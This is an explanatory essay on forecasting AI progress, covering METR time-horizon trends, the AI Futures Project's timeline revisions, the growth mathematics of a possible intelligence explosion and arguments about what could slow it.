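METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For every AI, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, and an AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of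 the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives the first five readings below. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The last reading comes from a news report on that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

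| System | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported in November 2026 | About a working week |

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 167 times the 12-hour horizon of February 2026, so a one-year horizon was about 7.4 doublings away at that point. METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, 7.4 doublings would take 4.3 years and end in mid-2030. At one doubling every four months, which is closer to the pace since 2024, they would take 2.5 years and end in August 2028.

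The newer reading hardly changes these dates. From a 40-hour week in November 2026, 5.6 doublings remain. They would end in mid-2028, after 1.7 years, at the latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months (Faisal's figure), or in early 2030, after 3.3 years, at one every seven months. Cotra underestimated the speed of progress in 2026. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Opus 4.6 reached half the median within weeks, as Cotra acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

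The predicted date depends most on the doubling time, which may lengthen. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Since 2024, companies have rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and is rewarded for success, but they can't keep up that pace once it uses a large share of their computing. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

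The starting point is uncertain as well. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if each doubling takes four months. The system solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

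Some doublings of task length are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4 to o1 look less impressive. It can't explain the fast growth since GPT-5, because all of that growth was above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with length.

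### Why no horizon equals AGI

A system with a one-year horizon would not necessarily be AGI, and forecasters disagree about what would be. Kokotajlo has asked whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough to automate coding, or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. The difference is about ten doublings, which would take more than three years even at the present rate.

One difficulty is that the tasks are tidier than real work. METR warns that it timed people new to a project, who take longer than those who know it well, and that time horizons in other fields may differ by several orders of magnitude. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources and rarely punish mistakes. Automatic scoring also excludes tasks that require much judgement. AI did worse when METR included some of these in its November update.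 According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Another complaint, made by Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, is that 50% reliability is a low bar. Raising it to 80% changes the date less than one might expect. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, the horizon falls from about 16 hours to about 4, a loss of two doublings, or eight months. Many jobs require 99%, but nobody has good measurements at that level because METR would need far more tasks to make them.

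Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the extrapolations with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, AI handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, so it would not by itself delay general AI by decades. Naam's growth data weaken the short forecasts more. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could do at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the METR trend implies. If that continues, the gap will widen every month and the benchmark will be a poor guide to any date. However, four months is a short period, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as they come to trust it.

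### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its December 2025 model around METR's trend. Unlike a plain extrapolation, the model allows for changes in how fast computing power and research staff grow, and for AI speeding up its own development, all of which could change the trend. It runs many simulations with different parameter values. Some of the values come from data, and the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

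The first stage ends with an Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model converts METR's horizons into effective compute, uses a guess for the horizon that an AC needs, and calculates when effective compute will be high enough. The date is most sensitive to whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier. Kokotajlo thinks it should, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, assuming steady doubling delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. Using the faster four-month trend as well brought it back to 2030.

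In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the team's term for judgement about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to learn from them. The stage ends with an SAR, whose judgement matches that of the best human researcher. How long the stage lasts depends on how good AI's judgement already is when coding becomes automatic, and how quickly it improves as effective compute grows. The benefit of automatic coding is limited because experiments still need computing power, and a company can soon have more code than it has the computing power to run.

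The third stage runs from SAR to superintelligence. Better judgement makes each experiment more valuable, but new ideas become harder to find, and the outcome depends largely on which effect is stronger. In the median case with Lifland's settings, if judgement were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 45 months when each is 20% longer than the one before, but 17 months when each is 30% shorter.

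The full model also lets computing power grow, so AI can still reach superintelligence when judgement alone would not be enough. It gave a 26% chance of going from AC to superintelligence within a year. Lifland raised this to 30%, partly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and manufacture. Lifland also moved the AC date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

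### From *AI 2027* to August 2026

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. AI fully automates coding there in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The scenario has one ending in which the race continues and another in which people slow it down. If the AI shares its makers' goals, people begin to colonise space around 2030. Alexander, who helped write it, suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

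The scenario's numerical predictions can be checked against later results. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and the August update gives a range of 70–90%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the best score on a test of software repairs would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

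The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of the predicted amount, and that the 65% average mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The predicted intelligence explosion depends on the research speed-up, so the scenario could match most of its numbers and still be wrong about the explosion. The team replied that revenue, which is a better sign of practical usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction.

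The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates since publication. The dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and from the group's April and August updates. The August row also gives the 10th and 90th percentiles, from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
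|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |

The forecast dates moved later during 2025 mainly because the team corrected its model. With Lifland's median settings, the new version put full coding automation up to five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much partly automated research speeds up progress. The old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower growth in computing and staff added about a year, and so did the need for computing power to run experiments. Changes to other parameters added the remaining year.

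New evidence had more influence on the April 2026 revision. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon an AC would need, at 80% success, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

By August the team had two alternatives to METR's trend. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the AI Futures Project prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an AC would need an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

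All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates in the full model, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the same person guessed the inputs to all three. The team acknowledges that it may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed its existing views.

Both men were very unsure when superintelligence would arrive. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2195, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Kokotajlo had the earlier median for AGI but the later 90th percentile for superintelligence, which falls outside the 150-year window. A few weeks earlier, he had given only a 6% chance that AGI would not exist by 2050. Together, his forecasts imply at least a 4% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 but superintelligence does not arrive until after 2195. His late dates for superintelligence therefore come partly from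 futures in which self-improvement stalls, as well as from those in which AGI is late.

### The surprise of November 2026

In August, Lifland's median for the AC was January 2030. By 10 November, Lifland and the rest of the team expected an SAR, a harder milestone, during 2027, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. From that study, they inferred that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. In their August forecasts, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

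The probability was so low partly because of the corrections made in 2025. Under the revised assumptions, faster coding does much less for overall progress because research is soon limited by a shortage of computing power for experiments. If progress rose with the square root of labour, for example, a speed-up of 1.7 would require nearly three times the labour. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI had only doubled the speed of coding, which is just part of research. The team's search for the mistake was preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

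The model may also have been less wrong than it seems. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If both figures are right, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2.

The team made a new forecast by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for an SAR. This filtering selects the few parameter combinations that happen to fit, but it can't correct wrong equations, and a result with less than a 4% chance is a good reason to suspect the equations. Simpler extrapolations gave somewhat later dates: July or September 2027 from the recent improvement in research judgement, late 2027 from the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and mid-2028 from staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. The agreement among these forecasts is weaker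 support than it seems, because much of the evidence comes from one company and each method assumes that a recent trend will continue.

Mowshowitz thinks the revision was in the right direction but went too far, and puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people deliberately slowed development. He also thinks forecasters should have made a large part of this change months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the acceleration in public.

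## The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion

A company with an SAR could leave all its AI research to machines. Whether progress then exploded would depend on how much each improvement sped up the next and how long each round of improvement took. Most of the mathematics concerns the speed-up. The length of a round matters at least as much but has received much less attention.

### One turn of the loop

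*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loop would run inside an AI company. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

AI systems write code, run experiments and interpret the results. As they become more capable and cheaper to run, they do the work of a larger research staff. This helps an AI company find improvements sooner, such as better training methods or more useful practice tasks, which it uses to build its next system. The company then uses that system for research, so the next cycle begins with the equivalent of a larger staff than the last.

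This staff could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day. An AI produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems. Even 2 million would be far more than the thousands of researchers at the frontier companies.

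Other technologies also contribute to their own development. Engineers design computer chips with tools that run on earlier chips, for example. But a faster chip speeds up only the part of the work that those tools do, while an AI that did all the research would speed up all of it.

### The growth equation

In its simplest form, the loop is a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the starting pace. The growth exponent, r, determines how much faster a better AI improves. When A doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2^r, which is about 1.4 if r is 0.5, 2 if r is 1, and 4 if r is 2.

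Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1), which is why r = 1 is the dividing line. If r is below 1, the rate falls as A rises, so AI keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, the rate is constant and A grows exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long. If r is above 1, the rate rises with A, and each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor.

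Doubling times that shrink in this way add up to a finite total, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. The equation therefore reaches infinity on a definite date. Starting from A = 1, the solution is

A = 1 / [1 − (r − 1)kt]^(1/(r − 1))

and the bottom of the fraction reaches zero when t = 1/[(r − 1)k]. If AI starts out at a pace of one doubling a year, k is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), and infinity comes after 1.44/(r − 1) years. Growth is already speeding up during that first year, so the first doubling takes less than a year. If it takes a full year, infinity comes a little later.

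| Growth exponent r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years to infinity from a starting pace of one doubling a year | Years to infinity if the first doubling takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 87% | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. He treats the date when the equation makes it infinite as a sign that something missing from the equation must take over before then. Chan and colleagues give two reasons why this must happen: some problems have to be solved in sequence, no matter how many researchers there are, and hardware can run only so fast.

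The equation could still be roughly accurate for a while. With r = 1.5 and a first doubling of one year, capability grows about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, in 3.3 years, about five weeks before the equation gives an infinite value. Under steady exponential growth, the same gain would take ten years. So even if the equation failed completely after ten doublings, its prediction of an intelligence explosion could still be correct.

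### Where the growth exponent comes from

To work out r, researchers have borrowed from the economics of innovation. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research raises a society's level of technology, A:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The parameter λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way, for instance by unknowingly working on the same idea. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as much. The parameter β allows for ideas becoming harder to find once people have found the easy ones. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth the same researchers can achieve.

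With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, technology can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones argued that technology had grown steadily because better technology also allowed the population to grow exponentially, which kept up the supply of ideas.

AI could make the supply of researchers grow much faster. If AI does all the research, L equals the available computing power, C, multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it, A. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and that efficiency improves about tenfold. Together, these would let companies run about 25 times as many AIs each year as the year before, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI and human research effort were equal one year and both trends held, total effort would be about 13 times as large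 a year later.

Replacing L with CA in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power is fixed, this has the same form as the simple growth equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Doubling A doubles the AI staff, which multiplies their output by 2^λ, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides percentage growth by 2^β. Percentage growth therefore rises only if λ is greater than β, which is also when the exponent r is above 1.

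Chan and colleagues, like several other authors, use r for the ratio λ/β instead. Both versions of r cross 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they can differ widely. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 but the growth exponent is only 1.3. With a starting pace of one doubling a year, the equation reaches infinity after 4.8 years, but mistaking the ratio for the exponent would give 1.4 years.

Chan and colleagues use averages of earlier estimates from three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These give a growth exponent of 1.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that would have taken a year at the starting pace takes about five weeks. The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research and that neither computing power nor data runs short.

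The estimated λ of 1.40 is surprising, because λ is at most 1 in Jones's equation as Ord presents it. A value above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Capping λ at 1 and leaving β unchanged would lower the exponent to 0.99, just below the threshold for an explosion, but refitting the model to the same data would probably lower β too.

### What A measures

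In this derivation, A is how much research an AI does with a given amount of computing power. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion, in which the company gets more and more researchers of the same ability. He considers it something of a lower bound, because the company could also use its AI staff to make the AI more intelligent. That might help much more than extra copies would. As Chan and colleagues point out, even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

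An equation for intelligence itself would need a unit of intelligence, and researchers haven't agreed on one. The choice of scale can change how growth looks. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. But the scale is logarithmic, so a program's odds of beating a given player have grown roughly exponentially. A claim that AI is improving faster than exponentially may therefore be true on one scale and false on another.

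The choice of scale matters less to whether growth reaches infinity, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite on the same date. There are exceptions, such as the infinite time horizon that Kokotajlo expects. Ord points out that an AI could reach this horizon just by being perfectly reliable on the kinds of task that METR sets. It could still be bad at learning on the job or having original ideas, and other systems could still be far more capable.

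### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the simple equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this is specific to raising A to a power. He replaces kA^r with f(A), which stands for any rule relating the rate of improvement to the current level of capability.

A convergence test then determines whether capability reaches infinity on a definite date. Capability takes a time of dA/f(A) to rise by a small step dA, so the total time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If this total is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote at a definite date; otherwise, capability is finite on every date, however fast it grows.

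For f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, the total time is exactly one unit. For f(A) = A, it has no limit, which is why exponential growth never reaches infinity. For f(A) = A log A, the total time also increases without limit, but extremely slowly. If capability starts at 2.7 and time is in years, this growth takes it to 15 after one year, about 1,600 after two and about 530 million after three. Capability eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite.

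This kind of growth could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as that number grew, in proportion to its logarithm. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the same argument in 2003, partly because he struggled to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But only a narrow range of rules produces growth that is faster than exponential without reaching infinity, and researchers getting in each other's way could easily push growth out of that range. Ord would consider this possibility a minor point if progress were really continuous.

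### Why a fixed generation time rules out infinity

Progress comes in steps, because a company has to design, train and test a better system before that system can contribute to research. The generation time is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. If it is fixed, only a limited number of generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date must be finite.

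The rule f(A) = A² shows how much difference this makes. In the continuous version, capability rises from 1 to infinity in one year. If each generation takes a year and adds the square of current capability, the level is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This growth is still much faster than exponential, but it does not reach infinity in a finite time.

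To reach infinity, AI would have to complete infinitely many generations in a finite time. Successive generations would have to shorten quickly enough for their total length to stay below some limit. The table shows how many years a given number of generations would take if the first took one year.

| Generations completed | Every generation takes 1 year | Generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years | Generations take 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … years | Generations halve, but never take less than a month |
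|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | Just under 2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | Just under 2 | 9.9 |
| Infinitely many | Never | Never | 2 | Never |

If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, even a modest fixed gain from each generation would take capability to infinity in two years. Shrinking towards zero more slowly can fail to do this. If generations take 1, ½, ⅓ of a year and so on, a million of them fit into about 14 years, but the total time has no limit. If every generation takes a year, no gain would be large enough to reach infinity in a finite time. Setting a minimum of one month in the halving case also prevents infinite capability in a finite time, though it leaves the first four generations unchanged.

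Ord traces the idea that each generation takes less time than the last to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs taking over the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computer speed would become infinite.

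Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, apply similar reasoning to modern AI, arguing that AI able to do all the work of AI development could set off a runaway feedback loop without more chips. Training time is an obstacle, since a large run can take three months or more. According to the summary published by Forethought, a research organisation, better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, and could keep speeding them up. If the first generation took three months to train and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into 30 months.

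Eth and Davidson do not suggest that such improvements could go on forever, and Ord thinks the generation time will almost certainly reach a minimum. An AI can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

He therefore thinks it plausible that growth would go through several phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate, and it levels off as AI approaches some upper limit. In this case, monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would mean that progress was accelerating, but not that it was heading for a vertical asymptote.

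Progress could be worryingly fast even without an asymptote. If AI research ran ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year, which would already count as an intelligence explosion.

### An explosion with random timing

The equations so far give an exact date, though real breakthroughs come at irregular intervals. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the equation of Chan and colleagues but has ideas arrive one at a time and at random. Each idea multiplies capability by some factor, and the average wait for the next idea gets shorter as capability rises.

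Capability is still certain to reach infinity in finite time if λ/β is above 1, and never does otherwise. But the date is now a probability distribution, whose width depends on whether progress consists of many small ideas or a few large ones. The results below use the same values of λ and β, and a starting pace of about one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Effect of each idea on capability | Average months to infinity | Range containing 90% of outcomes, in months | Chance within 12 months |
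|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | Almost zero |
| Raises it by 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubles it | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

When progress comes from many small ideas, luck averages out and the date is nearly fixed. If it depends on a few big breakthroughs, the average date is later, but a very early explosion is more likely because one or two lucky discoveries are enough. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, since nobody has measured how large an "idea" is.

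Observers would not become relatively more certain about the remaining time as the explosion approached. If each idea doubles capability, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its average, whether that is two years or two weeks. It would also be hard to recognise an explosion early. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every idea, knows exactly how fast ideas would arrive under steady and under accelerating progress, and accepts a 5% risk of error. If each idea increases capability by 1%, the observer needs about 6.6 months to tell the two apart, which leaves ten months on average before the explosion. If each idea doubles capability, the observer needs about 17 months and has less than two left. A real observer would know far less. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth is heading for infinity, because that also depends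 on all the later returns.

Uncertainty about the exponent matters even more than luck. For illustration, Li and colleagues assume a wide range of possible values for λ/β, with a 74% chance that it is above 1. When it is, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because a ratio only just above 1 can delay the explosion almost without limit. So even someone sure that an explosion would eventually follow full automation could not give a useful average date for it.

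Li and colleagues also find that moving a constant share of a company's AI staff from improving capabilities to other work, such as safety research, only delays the point at which capability becomes infinite in their model. Preventing this, with the same λ and β, would require the company to keep raising the share, to 47% when capability was ten times its starting level and 85% when it was a thousand times.

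In a separate version of the model, an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay, for example while the company trains and deploys a new system. Any delay, however short, prevents capability from reaching infinity. During each delay the workforce depends only on what AI could do earlier, so it is finite and can make only finite progress. This agrees with Ord's result for a fixed generation time. Growth is still very fast. With a delay of three months, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

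### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could improve its successors through three different loops, and their generation times differ greatly.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using existing systems. A company can use an improvement almost immediately if it needs no new training run, and within months if it does. Eth and Davidson describe this loop, and Chan and colleagues focus on it because it is the fastest and AI is already improving rapidly at the work involved.

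In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips for existing factories to make. It may finish a design quickly, but manufacturers must make the chips and data centres must install them before the chips can run AI researchers. Chan and colleagues say that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years.

In the chip-production loop, AI helps build more factories or invent better manufacturing methods, and could eventually control robots that do much of the physical work. This can be even slower. Ord says, for example, that it could take decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. AI might shorten all these periods, but people or robots would still have to pour concrete, install machines and test the output.

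The loops reinforce one another because AI labour is computing power multiplied by efficiency. Software raises efficiency, while better chips and more factories raise computing power. Growing computing power can also sustain progress when software alone couldn't. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1. With a fixed stock of chips, the growth exponent is 0.5 and progress gradually slows. If computing power instead grows 2.5-fold every year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, efficiency eventually grows 2.5-fold a year too, and the AI workforce grows exponentially at a steady rate of more than sixfold a year. If the extra AI workers made chip production grow faster, progress could accelerate again.

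A software explosion could therefore stall and resume years later, when new factories opened. Davidson and others, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. The physical loops matter especially for forecasts over 150 years, because even delays of decades would leave time for many rounds of feedback.

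### Accelerating growth before AI

A similar loop may have operated through most of human history. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 studied population and economic growth over roughly a million years. Kremer found that growth had become much faster, and that its percentage rate had been roughly proportional to population size. More people had more ideas, which led to better technology that could support more people.

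If a population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, N, then dN/dt = kN², which is the simple growth equation with an exponent of 2. The solution is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite time, and the population doubles whenever the time left until then halves.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. Li and colleagues recount that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world population is a little over 8 billion.

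The fit failed gradually. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960, 67 years before the hyperbola reached infinity. The curve therefore predicted 6 billion by 1993, when the actual population was about 5.6 billion, and 12 billion by 2010, when it was about 7 billion. Percentage growth had peaked in the 1960s and then fallen. As countries became richer, families had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth. Von Foerster could not have predicted when this would happen from two thousand years of population figures, and a hyperbola fitted to AI progress could break down just as unexpectedly.

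But this particular cause would not apply to AI. People chose to have fewer children even though they could afford more, whereas a company that makes its AI twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips.

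## What could slow or stop the loop

Critics have several reasons to expect progress to slow down even if AI does all the research.

### Ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and each later one takes longer to catch. His main example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by using vastly more labour and money. The fall was even larger in drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AI systems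 doing research would face the same difficulty, because easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

Chips improved by far more than the 18-fold fall in research productivity over the same period. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If those chips had been running AI researchers, and the workforce had grown in step with the transistors, three million times as much labour would have been working on a problem 18 times as hard. In Jones's equation, λ/β must exceed 1 for progress to speed up, and for chips it is about 5. Chip-making also needs factories and capital, so this doesn't show that chips could have improved themselves explosively. But research productivity falls in almost every field, and that fall alone doesn't show whether a loop would slow to a halt.

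For software, λ/β is much closer to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. The chess figure comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. For comparison, the last row uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives for technology across the whole economy.

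| Field | Source | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Efficiency of AI systems | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | *Estimating Idea Production* | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Several kinds of software | Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 |
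| Whole economy | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.31 | None given |

Most central estimates of the ratio for software are above 1, but every range except Ho and Whitfill's for language models extends below 1. Erdil and his co-authors had their best data for chess, where the estimate is below 1, and they call their conclusions tentative. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25 but allows for about tenfold uncertainty in β, so the ratio could be above or below 1.

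Some of the central figures may also be too high. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. According to *Estimating Idea Production*, this method probably overstated the returns to chess research by a lot. Tadepalli also leaves computing power out of the divisor. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If computing power makes up half of research effort and has grown at that rate, Tadepalli's ratio drops from 1.07 to about 0.9.

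The largest disagreement is about how fast efficiency has improved. The estimates that Tadepalli combines run from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They could explain a nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If algorithms generally work like this, a company that stopped adding chips would soon make much less progress. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because companies kept scaling up, and that they might find other kinds if companies stopped adding chips.

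### Experiments need computing power

AI research is largely experimental, so a company with unlimited researchers might still have to wait for its chips. Economists use the following formula for two inputs that only partly replace each other:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

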